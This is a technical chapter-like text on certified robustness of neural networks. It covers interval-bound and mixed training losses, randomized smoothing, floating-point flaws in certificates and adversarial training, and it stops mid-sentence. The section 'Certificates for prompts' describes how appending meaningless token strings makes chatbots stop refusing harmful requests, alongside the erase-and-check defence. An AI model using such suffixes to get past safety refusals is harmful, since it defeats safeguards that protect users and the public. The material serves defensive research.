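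The verifier fails because too many ReLUs remain undecided. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, computed interval bounds for a PGD-trained network at the same ε and found that, on average, 65.5% of its ReLUs could be either on or off within the perturbation set. Branch and bound cannot split that many. Certified training therefore aims to produce a network that is robust and whose robustness a verifier can prove in reasonable time. The best current losses for this are unsound approximations of the worst-case loss.

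### Training on interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), does use a sound bound. For each training image, the program passes the whole perturbation set through the network by interval arithmetic. For every wrong class i, this gives an upper bound uᵢ on the score of class i minus the score of the correct class. Training then minimises

L_IBP = ln(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ)), summed over the wrong classes.

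L_IBP is the usual cross-entropy loss with the bounds in place of the actual score differences. Since cross-entropy increases with each score difference, L_IBP is never below the worst-case loss.

The IBP loss can be much higher than the worst-case loss, though. For the toy network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.5, but the true minimum is 0.5. If y is the score of the correct class minus the score of the only wrong one, the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.47. The IBP loss uses the interval bound instead, so it is ln(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.97. An input with that loss would be misclassified, but the network classifies every input in the set correctly.

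Without special training, the width of the intervals grows exponentially with the depth of the network. A linear layer multiplies the half-width of each input interval by the absolute values of the weights and adds up the results, as if all its inputs could take their worst values at once. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. ReLU layers narrow them again, but by much less.

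In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that the bound can be quite weak for networks in general, but showed that a network trained on it with a suitable loss and schedule adapts until the bound is tight. Each uᵢ is the score difference at the centre of an interval plus half the interval's width, and training can reduce either part. It can reduce the width by shrinking weights and by keeping ReLUs switched off across the whole perturbation set. In the IBP-trained network that Müller and colleagues examined, only about 1.2% of the ReLUs were undecided, but only 26% were on for an ordinary image, compared with about 37% in the PGD-trained network.

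This lowers accuracy. In the CTBENCH comparison, the seven-layer network classified 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training, 88.67% after PGD training at 2/255, and 67.49% after IBP training at 2/255. Researchers call this over-regularization, meaning that the loss restricts the network much more than robustness requires.

### SABR: intervals on a small part of the set

Müller and colleagues' method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), applies interval bounds to only a small box inside the perturbation set. It first runs PGD to find an image with a high loss. It then takes a box of radius τ = λε around that image, where λ is a fraction chosen in advance, and shifts the box inwards if any of it lies outside the perturbation set. If x′ is the centre after the shift, the loss is

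L_SABR = L_IBP computed on the box of radius τ around x′.

With τ = ε this is IBP, and as τ shrinks to zero it becomes adversarial training.

In the toy network ε is 1, and we can set τ to 0.2. PGD finds x = 1, one of the two inputs where y is lowest. A box centred on 1 would extend to 1.2, so SABR moves the centre to 0.8, and the box runs from 0.6 to 1. Interval arithmetic on this box gives y ≥ 0.5, as it did on the positive half of the range in the earlier proof. This bound is the exact worst case over the full set.

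Now suppose PGD starts at x = 0. Software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays there. The small box then runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Each ReLU is at most 0.2, which gives y ≥ 1.1. This bound holds inside the small box but not over the full set, where y falls to 0.5. The SABR loss is now about 0.29, well below the true worst-case loss of 0.47. For training, the only problem is that the signal is too weak, but it would be wrong to treat this loss as a bound on the worst case.

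Shrinking the box reduces the interval error more than proportionally because most ReLU inputs in trained networks are negative. A narrow range around a negative number stays below zero, so the ReLU outputs exactly zero, while a wide range crosses zero and passes its positive part to the next layer. Müller and colleagues proved that, with this kind of asymmetry toward negative inputs, a ReLU's average output width grows faster than linearly with its input width. The growth they measured across whole networks trained with IBP or SABR looked exponential.

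For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues examined a network trained with λ = 0.05. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the small box fills roughly one part in 10^4,000 of the perturbation set. The network nevertheless remained suitable for verification, with about 3.7% of its ReLUs undecided, and almost as many were on for an ordinary image as in a PGD-trained network. SABR also conflicted less with the ordinary task than IBP did. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the robust and ordinary losses, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP.

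### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, divided the network instead of the perturbation set. Their method, TAPS, passes the full perturbation set through the first layers by interval arithmetic. This gives a box Z of possible intermediate values. PGD then searches Z for the values that do worst in the remaining layers, which we can call g. A separate attack for each wrong class estimates how far that class's score can exceed the score of the correct class y:

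L_TAPS = ln(1 + Σ exp(max over z in Z of [g(z)ᵢ − g(z)_y])), with PGD estimating each maximum.

Intervals make Z too large, which raises the estimated worst-case loss, while PGD may miss the worst point in Z, which lowers it. Suppose the toy network forms the last layers of a larger one, and interval arithmetic bounds its input x between −1 and 1. IBP would use intervals for these last layers too and get y ≥ −0.5. TAPS instead uses PGD to search over x, and finds a minimum of 0.5 at x = 1. If the earlier layers can produce only values from −0.9 to 0.9, the true minimum is 0.6 and the TAPS estimate is slightly too pessimistic. If PGD stops at x = 0, TAPS estimates a minimum of 1.5, which is much too optimistic.

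Training both halves together requires a gradient that passes through the attack, from the point PGD found to the edges of Z. No such gradient exists, so Mao and colleagues defined a substitute. An edge receives the full gradient if the PGD point lies on it, and a share that falls to zero as the point moves towards the middle of the range.

In practice, training with a weak attack barely lowers certified accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, TAPS reached 93.36% with a single PGD step and 93.46% with 100 steps. The CTBENCH results suggest that this is because fewer ReLUs switch on or off within the perturbation set in certifiably trained networks than in adversarially trained ones. The loss is therefore smoother and easier to maximize with PGD.

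### MTL-IBP: a weighted sum

De Palma and colleagues combined the two bounds more directly. Their MTL-IBP loss, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), is

L_MTL = (1 − α) · L(x_adv) + α · L_IBP,

where L(x_adv) is the ordinary loss on the image that PGD found and α lies between 0 and 1. De Palma and colleagues call such a loss *expressive*, because changing α moves it through the whole range from the attack's lower bound to the interval upper bound. The true worst-case loss is somewhere in that range, so for every image some α makes the estimate exact.

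Nobody knows that α in advance, and it differs between images. In the toy network, a successful attack gives the exact loss of 0.47, so the right α is 0. If the attack stalls at x = 0, where the loss is 0.20, α must be about 0.35 to raise the sum to 0.47. Engineers choose one α for all images and judge it by the resulting certified accuracy. Useful values can be very small because L_IBP is often large. Researchers later tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 with a similar loss on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

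A related method, CC-IBP, averages the score differences from the attack with those from the interval bounds, then computes the loss. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, this loss is never larger than the MTL-IBP loss with the same α.

### Why the certificate is still a proof

None of these three losses proves that a network is robust, so a separate verifier checks the network after training, with its weights fixed. Müller and colleagues used MN-BaB, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound. For each test image, the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the correct label throughout the full perturbation set of radius ε, not just in SABR's small box. The proof depends on the weights, the image, the label and ε, but not on how the weights were chosen.

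Errors in the training loss therefore can't produce a false certificate. If SABR's attack stalls on many training images, the finished network may have counterexamples for some images, and a sound verifier will not certify those images. The network may also be robust but take too long to verify. In both cases certified accuracy falls. SpecRepair similarly uses its falsifier to find counterexamples for repair and its verifier to provide the guarantee.

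The approximation would mislead only if someone reported it as the result, for example by counting the test images on which the SABR bound is negative. Engineers can also overstate the percentage by choosing λ or α on the same images they use for the final count, but the individual proofs remain valid.

The choice of ε and type of change limits what the proofs cover. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) tested a CIFAR-10 network that had certified training for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. They could certify only 6.0% of images for changes with a total length of at most 0.5, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Such changes can alter a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the limit used in training.

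### What the approximations gain

To measure how accurate the IBP, SABR and TAPS losses are, Mao and colleagues computed the exact worst-case loss for every MNIST test image with the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues, which was possible only because the network was small. IBP always overestimated the loss, as it must. SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. Mao and colleagues had trained this network with TAPS, which might favour TAPS, but they report the same pattern for networks trained in other ways.

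It is harder to establish whether smaller errors lead to more certificates, because published comparisons were often unfair. Researchers tended to copy the results of older methods from earlier papers, which had used different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues implemented all the methods in one library, corrected errors in how earlier code handled normalisation, tuned every method and certified the networks with MN-BaB. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent.

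| Training loss | Accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 78.71 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |

The benefit is large at 2/255, where MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8.4 percentage points higher than IBP's and its ordinary accuracy is 11.3 points higher. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is 0.13 points, or 13 images out of 10,000, and TAPS certifies slightly fewer images than IBP. The unsound losses still improve ordinary accuracy at 8/255, by 1.5 to 5.8 points. In the original papers' figures, MTL-IBP led IBP in certified accuracy by 0.47 points at 8/255, so most of that lead disappeared once IBP was trained with the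 same care.

The difference is likely due in part to how quickly interval widths grow with ε. A network for the larger ε needs stronger restrictions before any verifier can handle it, which leaves less over-regularization to remove. Mao and colleagues found that the networks with the weakest restrictions always had the highest certified accuracy at the smaller ε, but they found no clear relationship at the larger ε. TAPS experiments show a similar pattern. Certified accuracy at 2/255 rose as PGD handled more layers, up to a large share of the network, while at 8/255 it was highest when PGD handled only the last ReLU layer.

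SABR's gains also depend on checking the trained network with a verifier more precise than interval arithmetic. Müller and colleagues trained networks with λ from 1 down to 0.0125 and certified each with three verifiers of increasing precision. At λ = 1, which is IBP training, the choice of verifier made little difference. As λ fell, interval arithmetic soon certified far fewer images, even though the training loss used intervals. MN-BaB at first certified more, because the networks had become more accurate, and then fewer once the restrictions were too weak.

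### A teacher that cannot be certified

The best recent results for ReLU networks come from a loss that moves even further from a formal bound. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a network on PGD examples. This "teacher" is accurate and withstands attacks well, but a verifier can certify almost none of its answers. A second network of the same design, the "student", then learns from it with the loss

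L_AD-CERT = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α · L_IBP.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they agree. The student therefore learns to give the same probabilities on an attacked image that the teacher gives on the unaltered one. In MTL-IBP, the first term is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, at least when the attack stays inside the perturbation set, but here the first term is not a bound.

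Melis and colleagues suggest that the teacher's probabilities make training smoother. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, however large it already is. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 80% and "dog" 10%, the loss is lowest when the student's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by ln 8, or about 2.1. This is plausible, but their experiments do not separate this effect from the teacher's other effects.

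The student's robustness depends on seeing attacked images in training. When Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and let the student copy the teacher on unaltered images only, its accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. With attacked images as the student's input, it was 73.62%.

With the IBP term, the student reached 79.21% accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. Its certified accuracy was 0.67 and 0.43 points higher than MTL-IBP's, respectively. Some of this lead may come from the verifier, because Melis and colleagues certified their networks with α,β-CROWN but took the MTL-IBP figures from CTBENCH. The lead at 8/255 is also not much larger than the variation in their own results, since AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 35.60% in a second comparison.

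That second comparison also shows how much the results depend on tuning. CC-DIST, an earlier method with a teacher, has a published certified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255. Melis and colleagues retrained it in their own setup and got only 59.80%, and their abstract's claim of an improvement of up to 5.40 points is based on that lower figure. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. CC-DIST also has the higher ordinary accuracy, 81.55%.

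SortNet, a different kind of network whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change with the input, still has a higher certified accuracy than all of these at 8/255, with 40.39%. At 2/255 it reaches only 56.94%.

### When tighter bounds train worse

One possible explanation for these results is that IBP's bound is loose and training improves as the estimate gets closer to the true worst case. If that were the whole explanation, engineers could improve training by replacing interval arithmetic with the linear bounds that verifiers use, which would keep the loss sound. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* with five sound bounding methods. They first measured each method's tightness by how many images it could certify on an ordinary MNIST network across a range of ε. They then trained a network with each method and certified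 it with the same method at ε = 0.3.

| Bounding method | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest method gave the best network. Across six combinations of dataset and network, IBP lost only once, by 0.7 points to CROWN-IBP (R).

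Training with hBox gave worse results than training with IBP in all six comparisons, even though hBox's bounds are provably tighter. On any given network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, so the best weights for IBP would score at least as well under hBox. Gradient descent must therefore have failed to find weights that good when training with hBox.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the bounds. One is *continuity*, meaning that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the bound. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x from −1 to 1, where w is a weight between −1 and 1, has a lowest output of exactly 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a straight line, either the constant 0 or the ReLU's input itself, whichever fits the input's range better. At w = 0 it uses the constant, and its lower bound on the output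 is 1. At w = 0.01 the positive side of the range is slightly longer, so it switches to the other line and the bound drops to 0.01. The gradient just before this point does not reflect the drop. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 1 in both cases.

The other property is *sensitivity*, how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by δ, the IBP bound is piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ's bound is a ratio of two polynomials in δ, because the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU depend on the weights and every further layer multiplies such terms together. For three linear layers of 100 units each, with ReLUs between them, the degree can reach 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

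IBP is the only one of the five methods that is both continuous and insensitive. On its own, this is weak evidence that these properties matter, since any other peculiarity of IBP would fit the results equally well. To test continuity more directly, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. One version added a constant amount on both sides. Others added an amount that jumped as the bounds changed but never exceeded that constant, so they were always at least as tight. With a constant of 1.5, the continuous version reached a certified accuracy of 77.3%. A version with few jumps reached 79.6%, so its greater tightness helped. The version with the most jumps reached 11.3%, about what a network would get by answering "1" to every digit. The evidence that sensitivity matters is weaker and comes largely from DeepZ, the only one of the five that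 is continuous but sensitive.

Jovanović and colleagues tried a range of modifications to repair the tighter bounds, but improving one property usually damaged another, and no modified version beat IBP. Researchers have since tried to smooth out the jumps with Gaussian noise, but Mao and colleagues concluded in 2025 that intervals were still the most effective bounds for training. Mixed methods can do better in some settings. CROWN-IBP uses intervals inside the network and linear bounds only for the final output. In CTBENCH, a version of it certified 57.11% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, slightly more than IBP, and 32.59% at 8/255, less than IBP.

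SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP avoid the problem because they get closer to the worst-case loss without using tighter bounds. They combine intervals with PGD, and gradient descent works well with both. An accurate estimate of that loss is still not enough, as an experiment with TAPS on MNIST at ε = 0.3 shows. TAPS normally multiplies its own loss by the IBP loss so that intervals still influence training, and Mao and colleagues varied that influence. With the IBP loss alone, certified accuracy was 93.15%, and the verifier needed an average of 2.3 seconds per image. The best mixture reached 93.62% in 6.9 seconds. With the TAPS loss alone, 94.5% of the images they checked withstood attack, slightly more than with either of the others, but the verifier took an average of 817 seconds per image and certified only 17.5%.

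## Randomized smoothing, where sampling yields a certificate

Certified training keeps a network simple enough for a verifier to handle, but makes it somewhat less accurate. *Randomized smoothing* builds a new classifier without analysing the network. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Lecuyer and colleagues derived certificates for such a vote, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) later proved, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, how large a change to the input the vote can withstand.

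The network inside the vote is the *base classifier*, and the vote is the *smoothed classifier*. The noise changes every colour value by an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In symbols, the smoothed classifier returns

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c,

where f is the base classifier.

The perturbation set here is a ball instead of a box. It contains every image whose distance from the original is less than some radius R, where distance (the ℓ2 norm of the difference) is again the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With brightness running from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 allows a change in one value from darkest to brightest, in 100 values by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps each, or in 1,000 values by about 8 steps each.

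### From a vote to a radius

Let p be the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy of the image x "cat", and suppose p is above one half. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the noisy copies are spread in the same way around x + δ instead of x. The smoothed classifier still answers "cat" if the base classifier gives more than half of these new copies that label.

All we know about the base classifier is that the images it calls "cat" make up a share p of the original cloud. They could form a region of any shape, so the proof looks for the worst one, which contains a share p of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted cloud. Each possible image z has a density in both clouds, and for normal noise the ratio of shifted to original density is

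exp( (z − x)·δ/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

The worst region consists of the images with the lowest ratio, added in increasing order until they fill its share p. This is the idea behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two statistical hypotheses. The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, so the worst base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with "cat" on the side the attacker is moving away from.

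This leaves a problem in one dimension. Let b be the distance from x to the boundary. In the original cloud, the position along δ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the "cat" side holds a share Φ(b/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Setting this equal to p gives b = σΦ⁻¹(p). In the shifted cloud the mean is ‖δ‖, so the "cat" side holds Φ((b − ‖δ‖)/σ), which exceeds one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than b. The certified radius is therefore

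R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

The vote changes when the centre of the cloud crosses the boundary. A base classifier can have exactly this flat boundary, so nobody can derive a larger radius from p alone.

### Estimating p

A computer can't calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues bound it from below by sampling. They run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then on 100,000 new copies to count how often it picks that class. A standard confidence interval turns the count into a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% probability.

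Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound on p is then about 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the certified radius is about 1.16.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the zero-failure formula for a clean random test gives a lower bound of 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The certified radius is then 3.81σ, which is 1.9 for σ = 0.5. No image can get a larger certificate from 100,000 copies at this σ and error probability, even if the network gives the same answer to every possible input. The maximum radius grows slowly with the number of copies, from 3.2σ with 10,000 copies to 5σ with about 24 million.

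### Why random draws are enough here

A random test that finds no failures does not protect against an attacker, who needs only one rare counterexample. In smoothing, a rare failure of the base classifier changes only a few votes. The attacker can choose where the noise is centred but not the noise itself. If 1% of the noisy copies of x get a wrong label, then by the argument above, a shift of length σ can raise this share to at most 9.2%. The certificate is about an average over the noise, which a small shift can change only by a limited amount, however irregular the network is.

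The defender also chooses the noise distribution and draws independent samples from it. Unlike the inputs in an ordinary test, these samples are certain to come from the right distribution, because that distribution defines the classifier.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier and only changes shorter than R. The base classifier may have a counterexample right next to x. A small rotation of a photograph can be a very long change by this measure, because it alters most of the pixels.

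A working system can only approximate the smoothed classifier, because it too has to sample. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote among noisy copies of an image is too close, and it has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's. On ordinary test photographs, the procedure abstained in 12% of cases with 100 copies and in 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the system keep abstaining by moving an image almost to the edge of the certified ball, where the vote may be nearly even.

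Each certificate also has its own error probability, usually 0.1%, so up to ten of 10,000 certificates can be expected to be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method with deterministic certificates, calls this error probability unsuitable for security-critical uses and adds that lowering it takes significantly more noisy copies. The second objection is overstated, because with 100,000 copies that all receive the same label, cutting the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only reduces the largest radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

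### Certified accuracy

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. Over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has a length of about 28, while the largest certified radius is 1.9. A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified 49% of 500 test images at a radius of 0.5. They noted that no other certified defence had been shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet.

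Later methods put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The two together can serve as the base classifier, because the proof assumes nothing about that classifier. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and many image generators use them. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested an ImageNet system that combines a denoiser of 552 million weights with a classifier of 305 million. Branch and bound could not verify a network of this size against a comparable specification.

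The denoised image still differs from the clean one, and the classifier may misclassify it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) addressed this by using a search similar to PGD to find noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, then training on the resulting images. As with SABR, the certificate does not rely on the search.

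The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

| Method | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 2.0 | R = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Denoiser and unmodified classifier (measured by Sun and colleagues) | 64.4 | 52.4 | 24.0 | – |
| σ chosen for each image (Sun and colleagues) | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 | – |
| Denoiser and fine-tuned classifier (reported by Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
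| Training on the worst noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

The highest figures come from only 100 test images, so the 74% has a margin of error of almost 9 points. The improvement from 68% to 74% may therefore be partly due to chance.

Most rows also combine several classifiers, because they use whichever σ works best at each radius. A deployed system has to use a single σ. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that a denoised classifier with σ = 0.25 certified 57.0% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1.0, because the largest radius they could certify with 10,000 copies was 3.2σ, or 0.8. With σ = 1.0 it certified 19.3% at a radius of 1.0, but labelled only 48.0% of the images correctly even with no radius required.

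Their own method uses a second network to choose σ for each image. They prove that the certificate remains valid if the chosen σ is the same throughout the certified ball. To guarantee this, they smooth the second network too, take the smaller of the two radii and divide the permitted error probability between the two certificates. On CIFAR-10, the system certified 45.3% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 17.8% at 1.25. The benefit is less clear on ImageNet, where fixing σ at 0.5 gave higher certified accuracy at every radius they report up to 1.5.

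Progress on CIFAR-10 has been mostly at larger radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues compare methods that use a 110-layer network. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy rose from 22% for Cohen and colleagues' method to 39.6% for SmoothAdv, another 2019 method, which trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues' own method reached 46.6%. At a radius of 0.5, their method is still slightly behind SmoothAdv, with 62.8% compared to 63.4%.

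### What a certificate costs

Computing a certificate takes as long as running the network once, multiplied by the number of noisy copies of the input. This time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, as it can for branch and bound. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Predicting an ImageNet image's class without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, and 65% of these predictions were correct.

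Denoising makes each copy take longer to process. On a newer graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image with a fixed σ and 23 seconds with their own method, even with only 10,000 copies. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that DensePure, which denoises in several steps, took 52 minutes for one ImageNet image. They trained a single network to label noisy images directly. They report that it improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 5.3% over Carlini and colleagues' denoiser and used 85 times less computation at inference.

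Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, take a more radical shortcut and avoid running the network on noisy copies. They run it once on the clean image, approximate its response to noise with a linear formula, convert the result into a simple probability distribution over the classes, and sample from that. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices and offer a theoretical justification for the certificates. But their confidence interval accounts only for the error from sampling the simplified distribution, not for the possibility that this distribution overstates p for the real network. The linear formula is also most accurate for small noise, whereas smoothing uses large noise. Unlike an approximation in training, this one can make a certificate false, so these speedups should not be ranked with the other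 figures.

### Small changes to every pixel

The specifications for certified training limited how much each colour value could change (the ℓ∞ norm). A ball can cover such a box only if it reaches the corners, where every value has changed by the full ε. With d values, a corner is ε√d away from the centre. A certificate of radius R therefore covers changes of up to

ε = R/√d

in every value at once. Cohen and colleagues proved that normal noise can't certify any set larger than the ball when p is all that is known, so no better argument from the same p can improve on this formula.

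On CIFAR-10, a certified radius of 0.43 is enough to cover a box of 2/255. SmoothAdv has a certified accuracy of 63.4% at a radius of 0.5, so its certified accuracy for the box is at least 63.4%, with a small probability of error. This is close to MTL-IBP's 64.41%. Covering a box of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' system certifies 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, compared with 35.41% for MTL-IBP at 8/255.

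The conversion gives a much weaker guarantee for ImageNet, where a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of only 0.66/255 per value, less than one brightness step. Covering 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 copies, σ would then have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter, so σ and R can be four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so under this argument higher resolution leaves the permitted change per pixel about the same.

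### Rounding errors

The proof uses exact real numbers, but computers round. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that rounding can make a certificate false. In their example, the base classifier takes a single input x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals x exactly. The result always equals x in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it can differ in the last digits unless x was itself produced by adding something to 210/255.

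With σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255 passed this check. Even with a simple, cautious confidence bound, Voráček and Hein obtained a certified radius of 1.26. At x = 0, which is 0.82 away and therefore within that radius, only 46% of the copies passed, so the smoothed classifier returned class 0.

They extended the trick to images by building a classifier that gets certificates of radius 3 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each image has a counterexample within a distance of 1. A dishonest company that knew an inspector's test images could deceive the inspector by combining this classifier with an ordinary network. Voráček and Hein found no comparable problem in the ordinary networks they tested. For one network with σ = 0.5, the standard procedure and their corrected version both certified 33.8% of 500 images at a radius of 1.0.

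Rounding can also cause false proofs in deterministic verifiers, but Voráček and Hein's correction is specific to smoothing. They round the noisy image to a fixed grid of brightness levels before the network sees it, so each noisy value comes from a finite list whose probabilities a program can compute as precisely as necessary. The program uses random integers to draw from this list directly, instead of adding noise and rounding the sum. With this correction, the one-input example gets a radius of 0.6, which doesn't reach the counterexample.

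If the program reuses the same noise for all test images, the correction raises the time per CIFAR-10 image only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. Drawing new noise for each image raises it to 31.7 seconds. Each certificate is valid either way, but with shared noise several certificates may fail together. The correction still relies on the base classifier not remembering earlier inputs, because a classifier that answered 0 a million times and 1 from then on could also obtain false certificates.

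### Certificates for prompts

Checking altered copies of an input can also give a guarantee for text, where adding Gaussian noise makes no sense. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) does this for harmful requests to chatbots. An attacker can stop a chatbot from refusing such a request by appending a string of apparently meaningless tokens (words or pieces of words). Zou and colleagues had automated the search for these strings, with a success rate of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 using 20 tokens.

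Kumar and colleagues' procedure, *erase-and-check*, uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To guard against additions of up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, it checks the full prompt, then the prompt with its last token removed, its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 versions, the procedure labels the whole prompt harmful. When an attacker has added no more than 20 tokens, one version is the original request, so the procedure will catch any harmful request that the filter flags on its own. Because the procedure checks all 21 versions, the guarantee has no sampling error when the filter is deterministic.

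Certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on the unaltered prompts. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, this accuracy was 92% on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had fine-tuned on requests from the same collection, reached 100%. Both figures may be lower for other kinds of request. The certificate does not cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it, and the procedure can still flag harmless prompts. In tests with up to 20 deletions from the end, the two versions correctly passed 97% and 98% of safe prompts.

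The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a guarantee against 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 checks. If the 20 tokens can form one block anywhere in the prompt, it takes about 1,800. If they can be scattered freely, it takes about 7 × 10^20, and even three scattered tokens require more than 166,000.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can require a lot of computation, and they propose faster versions without a guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected more than 90% of the harmful prompts altered by Zou and colleagues' attack, taking about 0.03 seconds per prompt. But it may skip the one shortened prompt that exactly matches the original request, so this result is evidence only about that attack.

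## Adversarial training of image classifiers

The image classifiers that best withstand small changes to every pixel have no certificates. Engineers produce them by *adversarial training*, and Mądry and colleagues developed its standard form. At every step, the training program attacks the network by altering images to cause errors, then trains it to label the altered images correctly. SABR and MTL-IBP use attacks from this method, and engineers have also applied it to a Go program.

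Each training step works as follows.

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each one to find an image in its perturbation set with a high loss.
3. Compute how the loss on these altered images depends on the weights, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Discard the altered images and take the next batch.

Adversarial training is a less demanding form of counterexample-guided repair. SpecRepair kept every counterexample and retrained until the network handled all of them, whereas adversarial training takes one training step on its counterexamples and then discards them. When the same image comes up again, the weights have changed and PGD runs a new search. Nothing guarantees that earlier failures stay fixed, and training doesn't use a verifier to determine when to stop. With ten PGD steps, each update also takes eleven gradient computations,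 compared with one in standard training.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, the aim is to

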